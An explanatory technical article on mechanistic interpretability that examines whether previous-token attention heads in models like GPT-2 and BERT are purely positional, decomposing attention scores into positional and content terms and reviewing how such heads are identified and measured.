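# How positional are previous-token heads? Position and content in their attention

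## What is a previous-token head, and what would make it purely positional?

A previous-token head is an attention head that, on average, gives most of its attention to the token one place back. Attention heads are the components that move information between the tokens of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers who try to reverse engineer trained networks have found previous-token heads in models from BERT to GPT-2. They include these heads in explanations of how a model repeats a name it has seen before, or how it puts a split word back together.

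A previous-token head is usually described as working by position, meaning that it attends to the token one place back, whatever that token is. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists it under "positional heads", along with heads that attend to the current token or the next one. This is fine as a rough label, but "positional" can mean several things, and a head can be positional in one sense while its attention still changes with the words in the input.

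### Attention in brief

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer reads the vector and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Before the first layer, it holds only an embedding of the token and, in some models, an embedding of its position.

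An attention head turns the residual stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is the attention score $s_{ij}$. (Models also divide it by a constant, which the scores below already include.) A causal mask limits $j$ to the current position and earlier ones. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

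$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores in a row. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the weights. If one score is 2 higher than another, its weight is always $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large.

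Elhage and colleagues also point out that a head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and that a separate computation, using its values and output matrix, determines what information it moves. Whether a head is positional therefore depends on its queries and keys.

### What the head passes on

The value side of a previous-token head copies information about the previous token into the residual stream of the current one. Ferrando and colleagues mention one direct use, joining names that span two tokens. The best-known use is in induction, where the model completes a sequence it has already seen.

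The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* works through an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*. The text begins with "Mr. Dursley", runs on for a few sentences, and stops at "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so the right continuation is "ley". In the standard account the model gets there as follows:

- At the first "ley", a previous-token head in an early layer copies in the information that the token before was "urs".
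- At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions whose *previous* token was "urs". The first "ley" is such a position, so the head attends to it.
- The induction head copies "ley" into its output and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains why this takes two heads. A single head computes its attention score from the information at the two positions involved. To attend to "ley", it would need information about the token before "ley", which isn't available at that position until an earlier head copies it there.

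They tested the idea by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models each head blends the key at every position with the key one position earlier, in a proportion that training sets:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Smearing the keys gives the model a one-place shift that it would otherwise have to learn. Ordinary one-layer models improve little at prediction as the context grows. With smeared keys they do improve, and two-layer models start to improve this way earlier in training. So a one-place shift of the keys is enough for a model to acquire the ability. An ordinary model has to produce the shift with attention heads, whose patterns may be untidy, and the experiment doesn't show how cleanly they do it.

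Induction can also work without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has heads which attend to earlier copies of the current token and copy their positions. A later head then shifts the copied position forward by one and attends there. This works only if the residual stream contains position information. The two-head circuit with a previous-token head is still the standard account. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls it "token induction" and adds a second route that copies the meaning of a whole multi-token span.

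### Splitting the score into position and content

Suppose the input to a head at position $i$ is the sum of a token part $t_i$ and a position part $p_i$. Fold the query and key matrices into a single matrix $W$. The score then multiplies out into four terms:

$$s_{ij} = (t_i + p_i)\,W\,(t_j + p_j)^\top = p_i W p_j^\top + t_i W t_j^\top + t_i W p_j^\top + p_i W t_j^\top$$

- The position-position term, $p_i W p_j^\top$, depends only on where the two tokens stand. It is the same for every text.
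- The token-token term, $t_i W t_j^\top$, depends only on which two tokens they are. It could, say, draw a surname towards a first name at any distance.
- One mixed term, $t_i W p_j^\top$, lets the current token favour some positions over others.
- The other, $p_i W t_j^\top$, lets certain tokens attract or repel attention from a given position, whatever the current token is.

Only the position-position term is strictly positional. The other three can change when the tokens change and the positions stay the same, so they count as content terms, including the two that contain $p$.

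The split has also been used outside the study of these heads. *DeBERTa* (2020) introduces a language model based on it, with separate vectors for a token's content and its relative position, and names the parts content-to-content, content-to-position, position-to-content and position-to-position. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, apply the same split to the first layer of GPT-2, where a normalisation step and bias terms increase the number of parts to six.

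*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses a similar decomposition. It approximates each key as the sum of a position part and a content part. Taking the exponential turns this sum into a product, so each earlier token's share of attention is proportional to a positional factor, the head's "positional kernel", times a content factor. The kernel includes slightly more than the positional term above, because its query still contains the current token. The paper treats this dependence on the current token as weak enough to ignore when describing a kernel's overall shape, which is an empirical judgement that does not follow from the algebra alone.

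Two limits apply to the four-term version. It is exact only in the first layer, because deeper in the model the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads, in which token and position information have already mixed. And it assumes that position arrives as a vector added to something, which depends on the design of the model:

- GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding, one trained vector per absolute position, to the token embedding, so queries, keys and values can all read it.
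- The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues add position vectors only where the head computes its queries and keys, which keeps position out of the values and out of the residual stream.
- Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds no vector at all, and instead rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position, so that scores depend on the offset, the number of places between the two tokens.

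With RoPE an offset of one is easy to express. It is less obvious how a head could prefer "one back" when all it receives is a label for each absolute position. Elhage and colleagues answer this for position vectors made of sine waves. Take one pair of coordinates, $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$ for position $i$. Moving one place along the text is then a rotation by the angle $\omega$, and a matrix can perform rotations. If $W$ rotates the key's position forward by one step, the position-position term becomes

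$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i - j - 1)\big)$$

which is largest when $j = i - 1$, at any $i$. A single wave gives a broad peak, and several waves of different frequency add up to a sharper one. The peak also falls off equally on both sides, towards the current token and towards the token two back. That would fit the previous-token head in their own two-layer model, which attends mostly one back and, to a lesser extent, to exactly those two neighbours, though they do not make the connection themselves.

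### What "purely positional" requires

A head is purely positional if its attention pattern stays the same whatever tokens fill the positions. The pattern can still differ from one position to the next, and it must at the start of a text, because the first token can attend only to itself.

The simplest way for a head to meet the definition is for all three content terms in the expansion to be zero. They don't have to be, because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax. Two conditions are enough. First, for any given query, every token in the vocabulary must add the same amount to the score when it appears as a key. Second, changing the current token must shift the scores of all positions equally. A head trained on real text probably won't meet either condition exactly, so the useful question is how far it falls short and whether the shortfall ever changes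 where it attends.

Three claims about previous-token heads tend to travel together, and only one of them is the claim that the head is purely positional:

- the head usually looks one token back;
- its attention pattern does not depend on the tokens;
- it finds the previous token by reading position.

Saying that a head "usually" attends to the previous token describes its average attention, which reveals little about how that attention varies. A head that gives the previous token 0.8 of its attention everywhere has the same average as one that gives it all of its attention at four tokens out of five and none at the fifth. The first head could be purely positional, but the second could be only if its exceptions fell at fixed places in the text. A head can also be purely positional without being a previous-token head, for example if it always spreads its attention evenly over the last five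 tokens.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* splits the strong version of the previous-token story into two assumptions, either of which could fail without the other: that the head's attention pattern does not depend on the current sentence, and that only the value from the previous position matters. It tests this version with causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever should be unimportant under a hypothesis with values from other inputs and measures the damage.

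In ordinary text, a head could often attend to the previous token without reading position, by matching tokens instead, since "Angeles" usually follows "Los". One way to rule this out is to feed the model random tokens, so that neighbouring tokens are unrelated. The blog post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* does this with a two-layer attention-only model. The model's previous-token head, L0H3 (layer 0, head 3, both counted from zero), still gives most of its attention to the previous token, averaged over 500 random sequences. Small amounts go to the current token, the token two back and the marker at the start of the text. When the model receives position embeddings without token embeddings, L0H3 attends only to the previous token, apart from the first two positions.

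This is good evidence that L0H3 reads position. It also suggests that L0H3 is not purely positional, since putting the tokens back changes the pattern. It is harder to say how much of that change is due to content. If the model normalises its inputs, as most transformers do, removing the token embedding also scales up the remaining position embedding, which makes the scores larger and the pattern sharper even without a content term.

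Toy models show how much a head needs position. In *Sparse attention 2*, Liu (2026) finds that a single attention layer without position embeddings cannot reliably pick out a specific earlier token in a long sequence. Without $p$, only the token-token term of the expansion is left, so shuffling the earlier tokens just moves their attention weights with them. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu adds position embeddings to the same model, trains it to copy the previous token, and gets a previous-token head.

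However, *Real-Time Research Recording*, a recorded experiment on a toy transformer trained to predict the previous token, finds that a two-layer model can learn to infer position without position embeddings. The causal mask makes this possible in principle, because the tenth token can attend to ten tokens and the hundredth to a hundred. The first layer's output can reflect that difference, and heads in the second layer can use it to read position.

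### When content beats position

A head's attention scores can depend on both position and tokens, because the positional and content terms add. Whether the content terms matter depends on how large they are relative to the differences between the positional scores. As a made-up example, suppose a head's positional scores for offsets 0 to 4 are 1, 4, 2, 0 and 0, and the tokens in one sentence contribute −3 at the previous token (offset 1) and +1 at the token before it (offset 2).

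| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional score | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from position alone | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Content terms | 0 | −3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With only the positional terms, this is a respectable previous-token head that puts 0.82 of its attention on the previous token. Adding the content terms reduces that to 0.10 and puts 0.73 on the token two places back, even though the head's positional preference is unchanged.

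The positional margin is the gap between the previous token's positional score and that of the token with the next-highest one. Here it is 4 − 2 = 2. The content terms shift the balance by 4 towards the other token, which is more than the margin, so that token now scores higher. The 7.4 to 1 attention ratio that favoured the previous token now favours the other token.

A smaller content effect would have left the ranking of the tokens unchanged. With a content term of −1 on the previous token and nothing elsewhere, the previous token keeps 0.62 of the attention and the token two back rises to 0.23. The head still attends mainly to the previous token, but its pattern has changed with the content of the tokens, so it is not purely positional either. With a larger positional margin, even the original content terms would have had little visible effect. If the positional score at offset 1 had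 been 10 instead of 4, the same −3 and +1 would have left the previous token with 0.98 of the attention.

So we can't tell much from the size of a head's content terms alone. The same terms can redirect one head and barely affect another, because a head attends elsewhere only when its content terms exceed its positional margin. An average may not show this either. If the combination of tokens that redirects the head occurred at one position in twenty, and the content terms were zero at the rest, the head's mean attention to the previous token would only fall from 0.82 to 0.78.

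## How is a head given the name, and what does the measurement leave out?

Researchers usually find previous-token heads by looking at attention patterns. They run text through the model and draw each head's pattern as a heatmap, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to. The main diagonal shows each token's attention to itself, so a head that attends one token back produces a bright line just below it. They then average each diagonal over many inputs and decide whether to call the head a previous-token head based on its average attention one token back (offset 1).

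### From a line on a heatmap to a label

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, applied the averaging method to the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Four heads put an average of more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others put more than half on the next token, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask.

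In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) drew the attention pattern of L4H11 in GPT-2 small on an example sentence and noted that the head attends primarily to the previous token. They then measured the head over thousands of sentences.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, relied on the heatmap alone. They plotted the attention of the first-layer heads of a two-layer attention-only model on one string, "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", and looked for a reliable line below the diagonal, which L0H0 had. They call it "(primarily)" a previous-token head in the caption and write elsewhere that, by visual inspection, it attends "almost 100%" to the previous token. That is enough to pick a head for further experiments, but one short string with the same surname three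 times can't show how often the head attends elsewhere on other text.

The averaging method is still in use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) names L1H1 as its model's previous-token head because, averaged over multiple inputs, the head places most of its attention at offset 1. The paper's plots also show other heads with substantial average attention at that offset, including heads in the same layer.

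### How much attention is enough?

There is no agreed cut-off, and a loose one includes many heads. In an August 2023 count, offset 1 was the strongest diagonal on average in 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The same analysis ranked the heads by dividing the average of the second-strongest diagonal by that of the strongest, so a lower score means a cleaner head. L4H11 scores 0.01, L5H6 0.18, and L2H2 and L3H3 both 0.33. The next seven heads score from 0.43 to 0.52, with no obvious gap.

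The analysis describes L3H3 as giving the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined, and L4H11 about a hundred times as much. Neither figure follows from the ratio, which compares the previous token with only one other offset. Suppose a head's attention averages 0.45 at offset 1 and 0.15 at offset 2, with the remaining 0.40 spread thinly over the rest of the text. Its ratio is 0.33, the same as L3H3's, yet the previous token gets less attention than everything else combined. The ratio shows only that the previous token gets at most roughly three times as much attention as everything else combined in L3H3, and at most roughly a hundred times as much in L4H11.

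Diagonal averages also mostly miss attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first, that receives attention when a head has nothing else to attend to. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence. On a heatmap this attention forms a column, which crosses each diagonal only once, so in a long text it barely raises the average of any nearby diagonal. A head that splits its attention equally between the first token and the previous one can therefore look almost as clean on the nearby diagonals as a head that attends only to the previous token.

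Recent papers set the cut-off by rank or by a multiple of chance. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, keep earlier labels for heads in GPT-2 small and add the previous-token label to any unlabelled head among the ten highest scorers. Scores fall gradually down their ranking, so stopping at ten is a convention.

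Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a multiple of chance, which he calls selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ the number of target positions, which is 1 for the previous token. A head needs a selectivity of 30 to belong to a class, and 100 to count as part of a model's previous-token circuit. The attention needed to reach these thresholds depends on the length of the text. At 256 tokens, the length of Xu's synthetic sequences, the thresholds correspond to attention of 0.12 and 0.39. At 1,024 tokens, attention of 0.10 would be enough for the higher threshold, and at 100 tokens no head could reach it, because attention can't exceed 1.

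Xu also reports previous-token selectivities of $10^6$ to $10^7$ for some heads, but the printed formula can't give more than 255 for a text of 256 tokens. Dividing by the head's own measured attention to other positions, which can be almost zero, would produce values as large as those reported. Until the formula and the values agree, the threshold of 100 can't be read as an amount of attention.

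Xu's results also show that labelling a head only by its strongest pattern can hide its other patterns. Under this rule, at least 70% of heads in Pythia 410M and in the models with about a billion active parameters are labelled first-token heads, even though some of them also have a meaningful amount of another pattern. For these models, Xu screens every head for the pattern of interest, whatever its strongest pattern is.

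### What an average of 0.8 can hide

The previous section compared a head that always gives the previous token 0.8 of its attention, here called head A, with one that misses that token completely one time in five. Heads B and C are two versions of the second head. B's misses depend on the tokens, while C misses at every fifth position, whatever the text. All three heads give the rest of their attention to the token two back.

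| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention at offset 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Positions where the previous token gets the most attention | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Positions where it gets none | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pattern changes with the tokens | no | yes | no |
| Attention variability (explained below) | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

An induction head in a later layer would receive very different inputs from A and B. With A, every position carries a slightly blurred record of the previous token. With B, most positions carry a perfect record, but one in five carries a record of the wrong token, so an induction head that depended on B alone would fail at those positions.

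Reporting how often the previous token gets the most attention would distinguish A from B, but not B from C. Distinguishing B from C requires a measurement that changes the text while holding positions fixed.

### Attention variability

Vig and Belinkov introduced such a measurement to separate heads that depend on content from heads that depend on position. Let $\alpha_{ij}(x)$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ in sentence $x$, and let $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ be its mean over all sentences in the set $X$. Attention variability is

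$$V = \frac{\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left|\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar\alpha_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

$V$ is close to a numerical version of the definition of a purely positional head. It is 0 if the pattern is the same for every sentence. The mean is taken separately for each pair of positions, so head C's regular misses don't increase $V$.

At any position where head B's misses are unrelated to where the sentence begins, its mean attention is 0.8 to the previous token and 0.2 to the one before it. In a sentence where the head hits, its attention differs from these means by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Where it misses, the difference is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The average difference across sentences is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64, and halving it gives 0.32.

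The formula was written in 2019 for GPT-2, which attends only backwards. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) adapts it to BERT by letting $j$ run over the whole sentence.

L4H11 had the lowest variability of any head in GPT-2 small, at 0.004. If it varied only by switching all its attention from the previous token to another one, that score would mean about one switch in 500 tokens. So L4H11 was almost purely positional on the text that Vig and Belinkov used.

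But they used only sentences from English Wikipedia, and computed variability over only the first ten tokens of each to have enough data at every position. They add that positional patterns appeared consistent across the whole sequence, but a departure that depends on a long context, or on an earlier copy of a phrase, has little chance to occur within ten tokens. They also left out attention to the first token, so a switch to that token counts about half as much as other switches. Variability is an average, so a low value can't rule out a rare token on which the head fails every time.

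L4H11 also shows how a positional head can appear to follow grammar. It had the highest "dependency alignment" of all the heads, with 42% of its attention connecting words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. But adjacent tokens in the corpus had a 42% chance of being in such a relation, so a head that always attended to the previous token would get the same score regardless of what the words were.

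### Random tokens and natural text

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small predicts who receives something in a sentence. To check its head labels, the paper draws 100 random tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, repeats the sequence, and computes scores from the attention patterns. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the same kind of input for their ranking.

A high score on random tokens is good evidence that a head doesn't need familiar word pairs. It is much weaker evidence that the tokens have no effect, because averaging over random sequences cancels the effects of individual tokens. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* gives an example using L0H3, the head from the two-layer model in the previous section. When the model receives token embeddings without position embeddings, L0H3's average attention scores are almost flat, apart from a higher score for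 the marker at the start. The post attributes the flatness to the averaging.

A flat average could hide large effects. Suppose half of all tokens raised their own attention score by 2 and the other half lowered it by 2. The average would be zero at every position, but in a single sequence, replacing a token from the second group with one from the first would multiply the attention to that position, relative to the other tokens, by $e^4$, or about 55.

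Uniform sampling also changes how often each token appears. A comma is as likely as an obscure word fragment, so the punctuation and short words common in ordinary text are almost absent. If a head attended elsewhere mainly after commas, this would barely affect its score on random tokens. Natural text has the right mixture of tokens, but it also reintroduces familiar word pairs.

It helps to score a head on both ordinary text and random tokens. A much lower score on random tokens suggests that the head relies on familiar combinations, although the score may also drop because later layers behave oddly on input so unlike their training text. Similar scores on both do not show whether the head has exceptions, since different exceptions can produce the same average.

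### Shuffling tokens under fixed positions

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) tests for content more directly. It keeps the last token in place as the query and shuffles the tokens before it. Write $s(x, j)$ for the attention score between the last token and a token $x$ at position $j$, and $\pi$ for the shuffle. In this notation, the paper defines two differences:

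$$\delta^{\text{pos}} = s(x_{\pi(j)}, j) - s(x_j, j)$$

$$\delta^{\text{sym}} = s(x_j, \pi(j)) - s(x_j, j)$$

The first test puts a different token at position $j$. If the attention score never changes, only the position matters. The second test moves the same token to a different position, and if the score never changes, only the token matters. The paper proves that a head must spread its attention almost evenly if both differences in score are close to zero. A head with a sharp peak one token back must therefore be sensitive to the token, its position, or both. The paper gives each head a positional score based on how close the first difference is to zero, and a "symbolic" score based on how close the second is.

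The shuffle never moves the current token, so it can't detect how attention depends on that token. If a head attended one token back from nouns and two back from verbs, whatever the earlier tokens were, $\delta^{\text{pos}}$ would be zero for every sentence, although the pattern depends on content. Comparing sentences with different last tokens, as attention variability does, would reveal this dependence. The differences are also in scores rather than attention weights, so their effect on attention depends on the head's positional margin.

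### Sorting by part of speech

None of these measurements identifies the tokens responsible for a departure. One way to look for them is to sort cases by grammatical category. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) do this for BERT with an interactive tool in *ExBERT*. For L2H0, a head that attends to the next token, they take the word "of" in "to escape the din of her city" and search *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 tokens at which the head's output is most similar. In all 50, the head attends most to the following word. Histograms of parts of speech and grammatical relations show that the matches tend to be prepositions, like "of", followed by possessives such as "his" or "its".

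Hoover and colleagues conclude that the head is "truly positional" but has also learned to look for possessives after prepositions. The 50 cases support neither claim well. They are the nearest neighbours of a case in which the head attended to the next word, so they were unlikely to include cases in which it attended elsewhere. A simpler explanation for the possessives is that the head always copies the next word. Such a head would have similar outputs wherever the next words were similar, so a search starting from "her" would naturally return "his" and "its". The histograms describe the information the head moves, which can vary with the tokens even if the head always attends to the next word.

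A fairer version for a previous-token head would sample positions at random, group them by current token and by previous token, and compare the attention at offset 1 across the groups. This would reveal Head B's misses if they clustered on particular kinds of token. But the token one place back is often also the previous word, so this comparison can't distinguish a head that attends one position back from one that attends to the previous word. That requires a test that inserts something between the current word and the previous one.

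## How much of first-layer attention is position, and how much is token identity?

When a head attends to the previous token in ordinary text, the cause could be position, the tokens, or both. In GPT-2's first layer, the weights alone are enough to separate the two, because the residual stream there is only the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. The first layer is also a promising place to look for positional heads. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* scores every head of a model that uses RoPE, and high positional scores occur mostly in early layers, while heads in late layers tend to respond to the tokens.

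### Expanding the score into six terms

Kamoda and colleagues work out the split for the twelve first-layer heads of GPT-2 small. The input at position $i$ is $x_i = t_i + p_i$, the token embedding plus the position embedding. Before a head computes its query and key, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Apart from the division, all of this can be folded into the matrices and biases that come next. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation at position $i$, the query and key become

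$$q_i = \frac{x_i}{\sigma_i} W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = \frac{x_j}{\sigma_j} W_K + b_K$$

and their product is

$$q_i k_j^\top = \frac{q_i W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sigma_j} + q_i b_K^\top$$

The last part doesn't contain $j$, so it adds the same amount to every score in the row and the softmax cancels it. The key bias $b_K$ therefore has no effect on attention. The query bias does have one, because it multiplies the key. With $W = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $b = b_Q W_K^\top$, what remains is

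$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W x_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, x_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Kamoda and colleagues call the left part "comparison" because it compares the two positions, and the right part "self-assertion" because it can raise an earlier token's score whatever the current token is. Substituting $t + p$ for $x$ splits the comparison part into four terms and the self-assertion part into two.

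| Term | Formula | Depends on (apart from $\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|
| Token-token | $t_i W t_j^\top / \sigma_i \sigma_j$ | both tokens |
| Position-position | $p_i W p_j^\top / \sigma_i \sigma_j$ | both positions |
| Token-position | $t_i W p_j^\top / \sigma_i \sigma_j$ | current token, attended position |
| Position-token | $p_i W t_j^\top / \sigma_i \sigma_j$ | current position, attended token |
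| Token-only key term | $b\, t_j^\top / \sigma_j$ | attended token |
| Position-only key term | $b\, p_j^\top / \sigma_j$ | attended position |

GPT-2 also divides every score by 8 (the square root of the head dimension, 64) before the softmax. The plots in the paper omit this division, so the score ranges below are the published ones divided by 8.

The two key terms exist only because GPT-2's queries have a bias. Kamoda and colleagues point out that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in these layers, so this part of the analysis doesn't apply to them.

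### LayerNorm still mixes position and token

The position-position term and the position-only key term also depend on token identity, because both are divided by $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of $t_j + p_j$. Replacing the token at position $j$ changes $\sigma_j$ and so rescales both terms. Even if the other four terms were zero, the head's pattern could still change a little with the text.

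According to *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, the length of $t_j + p_j$, which is proportional to $\sigma_j$ once the vectors are centred, varies by about 20% in either direction as the token changes and the position stays fixed. Whether this variation can change which token scores higher depends on the size of the positional scores as well as the margin between them. Suppose the previous token has a positional score of 10 and the token before it has 8. If the divisor $\sigma_j$ is 20% above normal for the previous token and 20% below normal for the other, the scores become 8.3 and 10, and the order flips. With scores of 2 and 0, the margin is the same, but the order holds because the 2 falls only to 1.7 and the 0 doesn't change.

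Token frequency partly predicts the direction of the effect. Kamoda and colleagues find that rare tokens have embeddings with higher variance (the rank correlation between a token's count and its variance is −0.63), so they usually have larger divisors. This shrinks the positional part of a rare token's key relative to a common token's. The divisor at the current position, $\sigma_i$, is the same for the whole row and scales all four comparison terms together, so a rare current token flattens that part of the score without changing which position scores highest.

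The position embedding's contribution to the LayerNorm divisor is steadier. Gibson (2025) finds that position embedding norms vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, in both GPT-2 small and larger versions. Gibson suggests that this could help a model limit LayerNorm's side effects.

The first position is an exception. Its embedding has an unusually high variance, so its divisor is large. In heads where its undivided positional score is negative, dividing by a large number brings the score closer to zero, and so above the scores of other positions. Kamoda and colleagues propose that this is how the first token becomes an attention sink. The effect can fade in longer contexts, because positional scores near the current token grow until they exceed the first position's score.

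### How the positional terms favour nearby tokens

The position-only key term, $b\,p_j^\top/\sigma_j$, rises almost in a straight line as $j$ increases. It contains no information about the current position, yet it favours nearby tokens, because the causal mask removes everything after the current token and leaves the highest part of the slope right next to it. If the slope is $c$ per position, then

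$$c\,j = c\,i - c\,(i - j)$$

and the softmax cancels $c\,i$. What is left is a penalty of $c$ for each place back, so each step away from the current token multiplies the attention weight by $e^{-c}$. Kamoda and colleagues compare this to ALiBi, a positional scheme that builds such a penalty into the model by design. GPT-2 learned something close to it from a table of unconstrained vectors.

A slope like this can make a head local, but it can't make a previous-token head, because the highest point is always the current token. Something else has to put offset 1 above offset 0. The position-position term can do this, since it compares the two positions directly. (A token-token term that penalised identical tokens would also work most of the time, because the current token is always identical to itself. Such a head would skip the previous token whenever a word was doubled.)

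In GPT-2's first layer, the position-position term is wave-shaped. When the current token is at position 500, the term rises and falls along the text and is high for positions close to 500. This resembles the sum of cosines that sine-wave position vectors would produce, although GPT-2's position vectors are learned. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes how these vectors are arranged. A helix would account for both the wave, which comes from going round it, and a steady slope, which comes from moving along its axis.

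When Kamoda and colleagues add the two terms and apply the softmax, the attention ends up on nearby tokens. The ripples almost disappear because exponentiation flattens any bump well below the peak.

GPT-2 has to learn these preferences from data at each position, and it appears to have failed to do so at the end of the context window. For L0H0, the curves for current positions 1,019 to 1,022 nearly coincide, but at 1,023, the last position the model can represent, the position-position score is flat and close to zero. This is probably because the model was never trained to predict a token after that position.

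Liu's toy previous-token head, from the first section, shows how position vectors can select one token. The model has a context of four tokens, a vocabulary of 30 and two-dimensional embeddings, and it is trained to output the third token when it reaches the fourth. During training, the third position's vector moves to the opposite side of the origin from the other three. Along the direction that separates them, the product through $W$ is negative for two vectors on the same side and positive for two on opposite sides, so the fourth position attends to the third. The solution is approximate, and it gets worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context and better with more dimensions. Interference is a plausible reason, because two dimensions leave too little room to keep the token vectors out of the direction that the position vectors use. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and its token and position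 embeddings are close to orthogonal.

### Removing one term at a time

To measure how much each of the six terms matters, Kamoda and colleagues subtract it from the scores, recompute the softmax, and compare the result with the original pattern using the KL divergence. If $Q$ is the original pattern and $P$ the pattern without the term, this is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

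The divergence is zero when removing the term doesn't change the attention. In the made-up head from the first section, positional scores alone gave the previous token 0.82 of the attention. Content terms of −3 and +1 shifted the head's attention away from that token, and removing them gives a divergence of 1.46. A content term of −1 still left the previous token with the most attention, and removing it gives a divergence of 0.09.

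In GPT-2's first layer, the token-token term and the two positional terms contribute a lot. The mixed terms, token-position and position-token, contribute less. The token-only key term also contributes a lot, which is less expected because it changes a token's score regardless of the current token or any position.

Token frequency explains part of the token-only key term. The term's rank correlation with frequency is −0.68 in L0H7 and a weaker −0.31 in L0H1, so rare tokens tend to attract attention and common ones tend to lose it. Kamoda and colleagues treat frequency as a stand-in for how informative a token is. In a head that attends to nearby tokens, a rare word two places back can draw attention away from a common word like "of" one place back, even if neither is related to the current word.

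The weak mixed terms have a precedent in BERT. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) expanded BERT's first-layer score into four terms and plotted them for a batch of sentences. Both mixed terms looked uniform. The paper argues that a word has little reason to be associated with an absolute position, especially in BERT, whose training inputs join pieces of text at random. A model trained without the mixed terms averaged 84.47 on the GLUE language-understanding tasks, up from 82.96. That model also used separate matrices for words and positions and treated BERT's [CLS] token differently, so the gain can't be credited to dropping the mixed terms alone.

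If the mixed terms are small, a head favors roughly the same positions whatever the current token is, and roughly the same tokens wherever they appear. It would then be reasonable to describe a first-layer head with one positional profile plus a set of token effects.

Removing one term at a time can understate the contribution of terms that have similar effects. The slope and the wave both favour nearby tokens, so either can partly compensate for the loss of the other. The boundary between the terms is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding a fixed vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves each sum $t_i + p_i$ and the model's behaviour unchanged, but moves part of the position-position term into the mixed ones. The reported contributions are therefore specific to the embeddings learned in training. How each sum is divided between token and position does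 not affect whether the attention pattern changes when the tokens change.

### Two heads with opposite balances

L0H7 and L0H1 both have positional terms that favour nearby tokens. On real text from OpenWebText, with the current token at position 500, L0H7 gives high attention to the nearest tokens, much as its positional terms predict. L0H1 doesn't follow its positional terms in this way and attends mostly to the current token.

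The difference comes from the token-token term. In L0H1 this term is highest when the two tokens are identical, reaching about 16 for some tokens, while the position-position term varies by only about 5 over a broad range of positions. A token always matches itself, so the match at offset 0 outweighs the preference from position alone. On a heatmap, L0H1 would show a line along the main diagonal, like a positional head that attends to offset 0. But the line comes from comparing token identities, and an earlier copy of the same token can draw attention away from the diagonal.

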